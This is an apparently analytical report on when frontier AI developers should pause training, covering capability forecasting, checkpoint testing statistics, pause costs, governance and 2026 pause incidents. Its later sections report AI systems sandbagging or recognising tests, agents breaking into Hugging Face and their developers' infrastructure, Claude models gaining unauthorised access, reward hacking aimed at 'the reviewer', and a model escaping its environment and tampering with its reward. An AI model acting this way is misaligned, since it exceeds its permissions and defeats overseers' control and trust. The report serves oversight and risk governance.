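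Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. On four of the twelve tests, which covered school and professional exams and maths word problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily.

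Du and colleagues also tested Schaeffer's explanation on the exam questions. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, stayed at the level of guessing until roughly the same loss. A third measure improved earlier, but they argue that it can do so without real progress on the task. So the scoring rule explains some jumps but probably not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reaches much the same conclusion and adds that on some tasks, models that differ only in the random numbers used in training fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. For those tasks, even a perfect forecast of loss could give only the probability that a model will have the ability.

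The threshold of 2.2 is no longer a useful milestone. It applies to one mixture of English and Chinese text and one tokeniser, and by the original Chinchilla constants the hypothetical model would pass it on its first day. The finding that equal losses mean roughly equal abilities, with the data and tokeniser fixed, is still useful because it justifies using the predecessor's loss as a milestone. It doesn't show which abilities appear below that loss, where nobody has tested a model.

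### Forecasting test scores

Recent studies have tried to predict the scores themselves, with mixed success. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and score in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or fell as the models improved. One test of common-sense questions produced an erratic curve in one research group's experiments and a smooth curve in another's.

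Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They work at Apple and trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on carefully controlled data. They skip the loss entirely, arguing that predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss adds the errors of the two steps together. Their formula is

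−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. When fitted to smaller models, the formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points over twelve tests. The error was half a point on school science questions and 5.6 points on mathematical word problems.

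These results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed other groups' data over many tasks, some of them odd, while the Apple team chose twelve popular tests and controlled the training. The Apple team also left models out of the fit if they scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such results were too noisy. That is reasonable, but it means the method can forecast an ability only once some model in the ladder has begun to show it.

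The method is still useful to a developer whose new model has a predecessor. The hypothetical run uses five times as much compute as the predecessor, which is within the range that the Apple team tried. If the predecessor scored 50% on a test of laboratory planning and α is 0.2, the formula predicts 61% for the new model. If the new model scores 75%, something other than additional compute has improved it, and the developer should find out what. The forecast assumes the same recipe and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run needs a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which the Apple team also provides.

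A developer can also forecast test scores from the run in progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a later checkpoint's scores from the scores so far and the model's probabilities for individual tokens, on the grounds that the average loss discards too much information. This is close to what a safety team needs mid-run to judge whether the model will reach a risk tier before the next test.

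Hardly any of this work covers dangerous abilities. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) includes questions that Anthropic wrote to detect risky tendencies, but its 255 models were each trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, five million times less than the hypothetical run. We therefore can't infer from a 2-point error on science questions how far off a forecast for virus design might be.

Signatories of the Code already have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires each company to include this estimate in its Framework. The company may give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A forecast of test scores, reported with the errors of past forecasts, would be a good basis for the estimate.

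### Testing every checkpoint automatically

A score milestone requires frequent tests, which automation makes practical. Suppose the developer gives each checkpoint 2,000 questions of 500 tokens, or a million tokens in all. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this would take the hypothetical model 4×10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of what the training run uses in a day. Testing as often as Du and colleagues did would give the developer a new result about every two and a half hours. Long tasks with tools take more compute, but the main limit is the engineering work needed to keep the tests running.

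A program runs the questions on each new checkpoint and records the share of correct answers and the probability the model assigns to each correct option. It compares these with the forecast and the previous model's results, and alerts the safety team if they cross a threshold the developer set before the run. The results are available within hours of the checkpoint, rather than days.

The developer needs two kinds of milestone. One is triggered by an unexpected result, such as a score 6 points above the forecast, which is slightly more than the average error on the test the Apple team forecast least accurately. The other is triggered when a result reaches a set level, since a model that improves exactly as predicted can still become dangerous. A sensible level is well below the point at which the developer would expect to find a risk unacceptable, to leave time for a full assessment.

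No automated test directly measures whether a model could help cause a disaster, so developers use proxies, which are harmless or narrow tasks that require some of the same skills.

| Risk | Quick test during pre-training | Quick test once the model follows instructions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Multiple-choice questions on virology and laboratory methods | Finding the mistake in a failed experiment | Practical skill at the bench |
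| Cyberattacks | Spotting the flaw in a piece of code | Breaking into a practice system | Real defenders and large networks |
| Loss of control | Predicting the next step in an expert's record of a long task | Completing software tasks of increasing length unaided | What the model would do of its own accord |

The tests for pre-training are weaker because a base model can't yet use tools. Developers could improve them by measuring the loss on a small secret collection of expert solutions to dangerous problems. This measure is as smooth as the training loss and as relevant as a test, and it may fall while the model still produces no complete solutions. But recognising a good solution is easier than producing one, so a low loss on the collection is only a reason to look closer.

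Proxy tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses almost certainly can't guide someone through making one, provided that the testers have asked in a way that brings out what it knows. If it answers them all, it may or may not be able to give that guidance. Low scores can therefore justify continuing with quick tests, but high scores mean that experts should assess the model.

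### Capability indices

Some developers and researchers combine many tests into a single index. The usual method comes from school examinations. It assumes that the chance of solving a problem is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the problem, and a how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Given enough test results, the developer can estimate all three together. This puts models given different tests on the same scale, and the developer can add harder tests as models improve. An index is also less sensitive to the quirks of any one test, so a sudden rise is more likely to reflect a real gain in ability.

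Averaging is also the main drawback of using an index as a safety trigger. If a model gains 30 points on a biology test and nothing on nine others, a simple average of the ten rises by only 3 points, which looks like ordinary progress. Many indices lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, which makes gains in biology even harder to see. A developer can use an index to decide when a model has caught up with its predecessor, but it should also set a separate threshold for each dangerous field.

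### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. By the formula above, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 68% would raise a score of 90% only to 95%. If the predecessor scored 92%, a rule that requires an assessment after a 10-point gain can never take effect. The real maximum is often below 100%, because popular tests contain ambiguous questions and errors in their answer keys. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula with a lower ceiling for this reason.

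Tests can also be too hard, since a score near zero hides early progress. The developer should choose tests on which its previous model scored somewhere in the middle, and replace them before they saturate, between runs if possible. If it has to change a test during a run, it needs to give the old and new versions to the same checkpoints so that it can compare results from before and after the change.

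Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have got into the training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score rises without any new ability. If the score is used to trigger a reassessment, the immediate result is only an unnecessary assessment, but after two or three false alarms staff may attribute a real gain to contamination as well. Contamination can also hide progress. If the previous model had memorised half the answers and the new one hasn't, the two may get the same score although the new one is much more capable.

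The best protection is to write new questions, keep them off the internet and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on public ones. A model that gets 80% on the public questions and 55% on equally difficult private ones was probably trained on some of the public answers. Writing good questions about weapons or hacking is slow, though, and each outside company that runs the test increases the risk of a leak.

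### One test as both trigger and judge

Developers need one test to decide when a full assessment is due and another to provide evidence in that assessment, though they will be tempted to use a good automated test for both. The test that triggers an assessment should be quick and oversensitive, because missing a danger is far worse than investigating needlessly. The test used as evidence has to be accurate, and it may take weeks.

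Using one test for both also means that the repeat will miss whatever the first run missed. If multiple-choice questions don't measure a model's skill at planning experiments, asking them again more carefully won't measure it either. A repeat can even give false reassurance, because some scores cross the threshold partly by luck and the next result will tend to be lower. The developer may then declare a false alarm without having learned anything new about the model.

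Running the test hundreds of times creates a subtler problem. The engineers see the biology score every day and choose data mixtures and checkpoints partly with it in mind, so the score can become a target even if nobody cheats. After 60 days of such choices, a low score may mean only that the team has learned to keep it low. The same would be true of a loss measured on a fixed set of texts.

The Code exempts only the quick tests from the Appendix 3 standards, so a company can't simply present its daily score as the final evidence in a full assessment. But nothing in Measure 1.2 stops the company from bringing the same questions up to those standards and reusing them there.

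Before the run, a careful developer would have different people write two sets of tests in different formats. It would use one set every day and reserve the other, letting only the assessors see its questions and results. If the developer uses the reserved set on day 45 and then changes the model because of what it found, that set is no longer a fresh test, and the developer needs another by day 85.

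## Deciding whether a capability jump justifies a pause

One surprising test score should lead to a second test within hours, but it should rarely stop a training run, because chance alone will produce such a score in most runs. If the second test confirms the jump, the developer has to estimate how capable the model will be after more training and better prompting, and stop before that estimate reaches the level the developer has defined as too dangerous. Each day of pausing the hypothetical 100-day run costs about $10 million in chip time, which is a lot to pay for a false alarm but only about 1% of the cost of the run.

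Suppose the developer tests checkpoints from days 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85. One test has 200 multiple-choice questions on virology and laboratory methods. The day-25 checkpoint got 46% of them right, and the developer expected little change by day 40. On day 45, the developer learns that the day-40 checkpoint got 55% right.

### Luck or a real improvement

The 200 questions are a sample of all the questions the developer could have asked, so another 200 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

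SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, it is about 3.5 points. If each checkpoint had answered a different set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5.0 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 9.8 points. A nine-point rise would fall short of that and could be due to chance.

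The comparison is more precise if both checkpoints answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set then raises both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose the new checkpoint gets 34 questions right that the old one got wrong, and gets 16 wrong that the old one got right. If the model had not improved, each of these 50 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and at least 34 would have favoured the new checkpoint only about 0.8% of the time. Comparing question by question also lowers the standard error of the rise from 5.0 points to 3.5.

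Part of the remaining noise comes from the model, which chooses its answers partly at random. The developer can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging. In Miller's example, a test of 198 questions would detect a true difference of 12.9 points four times out of five if each model answers each question once, and a difference of 6.8 points if each answers ten times. (The paper gives 13.2 and 7.5, but these contain a small arithmetical error on its own assumptions.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 questions, averaging cut the standard error of a comparison between models answering the same questions from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

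For multiple-choice questions, the developer can eliminate this randomness by recording the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Miller advises against making the model always give its most likely answer, because that turns a 51% chance of the right answer into a certainty and a 49% chance into a failure. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that repetition cannot remove.

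Related questions make a test less precise than it looks. If five questions concern the same experiment, a model that misunderstands the experiment may get all five wrong. On three popular tests, Miller found that standard errors corrected for this were 1.1 to 3 times as large as the usual ones. The ratio was 1.9 for a mathematics test with the same problems in several languages. If the same ratio applied to the virology test, the standard error of the rise would be about 6.6 points, and a nine-point rise could again plausibly be due to chance.

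Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing test results, two test runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. A developer can measure how often its own system detects false jumps by repeatedly running pairs of tests on the same checkpoint. Any jump between the two results is false because the model hasn't changed.

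### Twenty-four chances of a false alarm

The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. With one test for each risk at six milestones, the developer runs 24 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

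1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71

The developer should therefore expect a false alarm in most runs, even if the model improves exactly as forecast. The true chance is probably somewhat lower than 71%, because the four tests at each milestone use the same checkpoint and often similar prompts, so their errors tend to occur together.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real jumps. The table shows this trade-off for a real jump of ten points on a 200-question test. Because the developer is concerned only with rises, a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. The last column assumes that averaging reduces the standard error to 2 points.

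| False alarms per test | At least one false alarm in 24 tests | Jumps missed, different questions | Jumps missed, same questions | Jumps missed, same questions and averaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 36% | 12% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 21% | 63% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 81% | 52% | 2% |

A developer that gives each checkpoint different questions and wants few false alarms will miss four out of five real ten-point jumps. It will miss hardly any if it reuses the same questions and averages ten answers to each. Answering 200 questions ten times takes a negligible share of the training run's compute. Writing good questions costs far more, and averaging doesn't help if the questions test the wrong skills.

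The developer can also combine a lenient threshold with a second test on reserved questions. The chance of a false alarm on both tests is 0.25% at each check, or about 6% over the whole run. With single answers to the same questions, this procedure catches 78% of real ten-point jumps, compared with 48% for one test with a similarly strict threshold.

In the example, the developer tests both checkpoints on 200 reserved questions on day 45. The day-25 checkpoint gets 47% right and the day-40 checkpoint gets 55%. If the model had not improved, a rise of eight points or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The developer also didn't pick this set for its surprising result, so the jump is almost certainly real.

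### What the test may have missed

The model may be more capable than a score of 55% suggests, most obviously because it has had no post-training. The s1 experiment showed how much a little fine-tuning can add in mathematics. The gain in virology could be much smaller or larger, so the developer should measure it, for example by comparing its previous model's last pre-training checkpoint with the finished version on the same test. If the finished version scored 8 points higher, a similar gain would bring the current model to 63%. Fine-tuning a copy of the day-40 checkpoint would give a better estimate but take longer.

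**Weak prompting** is another reason. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *EvalDetectBench*, a study of whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed models conversation transcripts and asked in several ways whether each came from a test. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20.

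The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fixed questions understated the models' scores by up to 0.08. For GPT-5.4, the fixed questions worked about as well as the tailored ones, but the researchers could not have known beforehand which models they would suit. A developer that reuses its old prompts on a new model therefore risks underestimating what the model can do. Prompts can also create a false jump if the new checkpoint is only better at answering in the requested format. Trying several formats on both checkpoints guards against both errors.

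The third possibility is **test recognition**. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models recognised tests, using 746 records. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. This shows that models can recognise many tests, but not that doing so changes their behaviour.

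Developers look for evidence of such changes by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Anthropic reported such remarks in about 9% of records from one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Li and colleagues report that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If recognition rises this much during training, good behaviour by a late checkpoint is weaker evidence than the same behaviour by an early one.

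Training a model to behave well can make it harder to evaluate. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

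Test recognition is probably the least important of these problems at the day-40 checkpoint, because the model has only learned to predict text and the test measures its knowledge. It becomes serious during reinforcement learning, especially in tests for loss of control. The developer can then use its access to the weights to find signs of recognition in the model's internal activity and suppress them, which outside testers without the weights cannot do. Li and colleagues summarise several studies in which this suppression changed how models behaved in safety tests.

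### Applying the safety margin

Before the run, the developer decided to treat the model as having reached the next risk tier if it scored 75% on this test, unless experts showed otherwise. At 55%, the day-40 checkpoint is 20 points short. But the developer also has to apply the Code's safety margin, which it can express as a condition for continuing:

S + P + U + g × t < L

S is the measured score, P is the expected gain from post-training, and U is an allowance for errors in the test. g is the daily growth in the score, t is the number of days since the developer saved the checkpoint, and L is the level the model must not reach.

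S is 55 and P is 8. For U, the developer allows 4 points for sampling error over the 400 questions and 3 points for weak prompting. These errors are independent and unlikely to be at their worst together, so it combines them as U = √(4² + 3²) = 5. The score rose by an average of 8.5 points in 15 days on the two sets of questions, so g is about 0.57 points per day. g is the least reliable of these numbers because it depends on steady growth, and a sudden jump may be followed by a plateau or another jump.

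The next scheduled checkpoint is from day 55, and its results will arrive on day 60, 20 days after the developer saved the current checkpoint. By then the estimate will be 55 + 8 + 5 + 11, or 79, which is above 75. The developer therefore has to stop training before those results arrive.

More frequent tests would let the developer train for longer. If it tests daily and has the results within hours, it can continue until the estimate reaches 75, which at the current rate happens on day 52. A full assessment of whether the danger is real takes three weeks and would not end until day 66, two weeks after the margin runs out.

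The Code may not allow the developer to continue even until day 52, because Measure 4.2 also covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. A binding order to stop on day 52, with daily tests and restricted access until then, arguably satisfies the measure. A stricter reading would require the developer to stop on day 45, and a developer that doubts its growth estimate should stop then under either reading.

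### The price of stopping

The hypothetical run's 145,000 chips are about as fast as Nvidia H100s. On 28 November 2026 an H100 cost $2.95 an hour to rent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a day costs

145,000 × 24 × $2.95 ≈ $10.3 million

A pause from day 52 to day 66 would therefore cost about $144 million, compared with about $1 billion for the 100 days of training. These figures are approximate. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53. The transaction price corresponds to $9.5 million a day and the advertised price to $12.3 million. Estimates also go out of date quickly, as the rent for an H100 rose by 35% between January and the autumn, according to data from the venture capital firm a16z reported in Asianet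 Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

The developer bears the full cost of a pause only if the chips stand idle. If it uses them for experiments, serving customers or training another model, it loses only the difference in value between that work and the paused run. It could also rent them out. Brokers such as Ornn place spare chips with startups on short contracts, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. But the market might not absorb 145,000 chips at full price. In November, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that the price of a newer chip, the B300, had fallen 7% since the end of October, as data centres in Asia tried to sell spare capacity to American customers. If the developer recovers 60% of the chips' value, the pause costs about $4 million a day.

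A pause probably costs a developer more in delayed revenue than in idle chips. If the finished model would earn $10 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late postpones about $380 million of revenue, some of which may go permanently to a competitor. This makes it harder to order a pause late in a run, when customers and investors are already expecting the model.

These costs are also the best reason to test again before pausing. At the 5% threshold, the developer would expect 1.2 false alarms per run, and a two-week pause for each would cost about $170 million in total. With a second test on reserved questions, the expected cost falls to under $9 million.

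### Alternatives to a full stop

**Testing while training continues** is the cheapest option and is sensible until day 52 if the tests are daily. After that, the developer would be counting on its own allowances having been too generous.

Slowing down spreads the same growth over a longer period. If the developer trained at about a third of normal speed from day 45, the model would improve no more by day 66 than it would have by day 52 at full speed. Training at full speed until day 52 and then stopping until day 66 would cause the same delay of about two weeks. The slower run is safer because it keeps the model less capable while experts assess it. Training at full speed and then stopping loses less time if the assessment ends early, because the developer may never have to stop.

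**Removing tools** does nothing in this case because the day-40 model has none, but it can be the best response during reinforcement learning. If a model starts attacking machines outside its exercises, the developer can cut its network access and suspend the hacking tasks while training continues on mathematics. The developer would still have to repeat the hacking tests, because practice in one subject can improve skills in another.

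**Tightening security** reduces the risk of theft, which is the main danger during pre-training. Because the Code allows security to increase in stages, a well-prepared developer will already have planned the next stage and can bring it forward. If its Framework treats the higher tier as acceptable with that level of security, and the new measures work by day 52, the developer doesn't need to pause. It can remove employees' access within hours, but moving the weights to a more isolated network may well take more than a week.

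**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** is the only option that makes the model less capable. Suppose the developer added a large collection of biology papers to the training data on day 30. It could go back to the checkpoint from day 29 and continue without them. Doing this on day 45 would discard 16 days of training, worth about $165 million, so the developer should first confirm the cause by briefly training a copy without the papers. If the developer goes back but changes nothing, the model will learn the same things again. The developer also has to delete the later checkpoints securely, because someone could still steal them.

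### Fixed rules and judgement

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an important advantage in the Code's requirement to define risk tiers beforehand, because a company that has committed itself to a limit can't quietly raise it when a decision is due. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts, makes the same argument in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The argument is especially strong for a pause during training, because people losing $10 million a day will easily find reasons to doubt a test. Both CSET and Papadatos acknowledge that companies choose the limits themselves. If the hypothetical developer had set its limit at 95%, it would meet its commitment without ever having to pause.

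The case for judgement is that nobody knows which test score corresponds to an unacceptable risk. Papadatos would like regulators to set limits eventually, as in aviation, where American rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But he accepts that this is still difficult for AI. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from long experience with parts and accidents, whereas no comparable record connects a virology score with the probability of an epidemic. A fixed rule will sometimes stop a harmless model because test questions have leaked into its training data, or let a dangerous one continue because nobody thought of the right test.

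This is a good reason to allow exceptions, but not to decide each case from scratch. The rule should determine what happens if people disagree or the evidence is incomplete, as it will be on day 52. The company's risk staff should be able to stop the run before the rule requires it. Anyone who wants to continue past the limit should have to justify this in writing with new evidence about the model, such as proof that the questions had leaked. This leaves room for judgement without requiring the safety team to prove that a half-trained model is dangerous.

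### Who gives the order

Measure 8.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, describes how a company can divide responsibility for systemic risk. A board committee oversees the process. Executives such as the head of research manage the risks of the models they build. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks and must not be responsible for research or products. An internal auditor or similar specialist reports to the board on whether these arrangements work. The Code doesn't specify which of them can stop a training run.

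The head of research is a poor choice to decide on a pause, because finishing the model is part of the job. The board committee is more independent but can't meet at an hour's notice. A sensible arrangement would let the chief risk officer halt training for up to three days without anyone else's approval, which costs at most about $31 million. The committee would decide on any longer pause and any request to continue past the limit. Restarting after a long pause should require both the committee and the chief risk officer, so that neither can give way to commercial pressure alone.

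Even so, a chief risk officer who depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion may hesitate to use this power. Measure 8.3 lists independence and suitable incentives among the signs of a healthy risk culture, but only as examples. A company could strengthen both by counting a well-reasoned false alarm as good work when it sets the officer's pay.

### What should end a pause

The order to stop should state what would allow training to resume, because people agree on conditions more easily before a pause has become expensive. In the example, training could resume if experts show, in the new assessment that the Code requires, that a fine-tuned and well-prompted copy of the model is still below the tier, even with the margin. It could also resume if they find that the model has reached the tier but that the safeguards for that tier are in place and have survived serious attempts to defeat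 them.

The developer also needs a new estimate of daily growth before it restarts training, since the old one did not predict the jump. It should test the model daily at first and use each result to calculate how many days of training remain before the next limit.

A pause shouldn't end just because a competitor has released a model or time has passed, since neither changes what the developer's own model can do. The developer should still set a date for reviewing the decision. Without one, a pause may continue long after the reason for it has gone, or managers may let training resume gradually without a formal decision. If no safeguard is ready by the review date, the developer can extend the pause, return to an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run.

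### A worked decision table

The table applies these rules to the example. The developer stops training on day 52 if it finds no explanation for the jump and the extra security isn't ready in time.

| Day | Finding | Action | Training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Score rises 9 points on the regular questions | Test both checkpoints on reserved questions | Continues | Safety team |
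| 45 | Reserved questions show a rise of less than 6 points | Record a probable false alarm and test the next checkpoint early | Continues | Safety team |
| 45 | Reserved questions show a rise of 8 points | Begin full assessment, test daily, restrict access and order a stop for day 52 | Continues | Chief risk officer |
| 46–51 | Estimate with margin reaches 75% early | Stop the same day | Paused | Chief risk officer |
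| 46–51 | New biology data caused the jump | Return to day 29, remove the data and delete later checkpoints | Restarts from day 29 | Chief risk officer and head of research |
| 52 | Security for the next tier works, and theft is the only serious danger | Cancel the stop and keep testing daily | Continues | Board committee |
| 52 | Assessment is unfinished and security isn't ready | Stop and reassign the chips | Paused, at up to $10.3 million a day | Chief risk officer, then board committee after three days |
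| 66 | Model is below the tier, even with the margin | Estimate growth again and test daily | Resumes | Board committee and chief risk officer |
| 66 | Model has reached the tier and safeguards aren't ready | Set a review date and work on the safeguards | Stays paused | Board committee |

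## Training pauses so far and what led to them

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their frontier training for safety reasons, usually after AI agents had accessed computers or networks that should have been off limits. Neither company has attributed a halt to a scheduled milestone. Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, lasted between 11 days and several weeks, and ended when the company judged its own fixes sufficient. Only months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its formal pledge to pause, so the written promises were a poor predictor of what the companies did.

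### The pledges to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the company's safeguards were insufficient.

The companies' conditions for pausing differed in strength. Anthropic promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate limit for training. Google DeepMind kept more discretion. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment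 on hold or adopt additional protocols. In later versions of its policy, internal councils approve a response plan at that point, which need not include a pause. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced a training pause in 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", although it accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the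 company.

Defenders of the change can point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, though many readers took the old policy as a promise to stop regardless. Still, a company that must publicly rewrite its policy before it can continue will attract criticism, which gives it some reason to keep its word. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. A company in that position could nearly always claim that it lacked a significant lead.

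OpenAI still promises to slow or stop work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard", and it presents its pause after the Hugging Face breach as an example of keeping that promise. Under this wording, OpenAI itself judges when its safeguards are insufficient.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, so it shut down the container service it used to run isolated programs for training (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). It also suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

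On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI said it was slowing down both because of the breach and because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI disclosed this evidence on 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested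 that the company might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI put its largest reinforcement-learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, on hold for more than two weeks. In the meantime, it trained and tested on a smaller scale to check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. In August the company called the large run "planned", so it is unclear whether the hold interrupted training or delayed its start.

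Before restarting, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of programs written by its models and rearranged its networks so that one compromised service would not give access to the internet. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In September, Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic. The rule can stop a run far sooner than a test at a milestone can, but only if the monitoring detects what the model is doing.

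OpenAI published no test score that would have allowed the large run to resume. Four days after restarting it, the company announced that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level. OpenAI had made resumption depend on safeguards, and the framework allows work on a Critical model if they are strong enough. Outsiders therefore have to trust OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, arguing that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whatever the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, cautions that nothing guarantees the companies will do so.

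### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and pause

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another from its own testing. In response, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that the company also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with the software and grader the model practises with.

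This pause was narrower than OpenAI's, because a developer can remove the risky exercises and continue training on the others. Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment. It had to adapt the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for learning to evade it. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited manual review or a better classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause the next day, based on Anthropic's account.

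In the same post, Anthropic disclosed two earlier interventions. In February it had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, because the model was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks (reward hacking). The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these behaviors appeared and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

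In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments, the exercises its models train on, for about a month. Its staff were creating environments faster than its review system could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic doesn't report that training itself stopped.

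Anthropic tested how much such defects matter by training a model on 80 real environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment concentrated 80 flawed environments in one run, so it shows what can happen rather than what a few overlooked defects usually do. It does support checking environments before a stage of training begins, since testing the finished model would reveal the behaviour only after the model had learned it.

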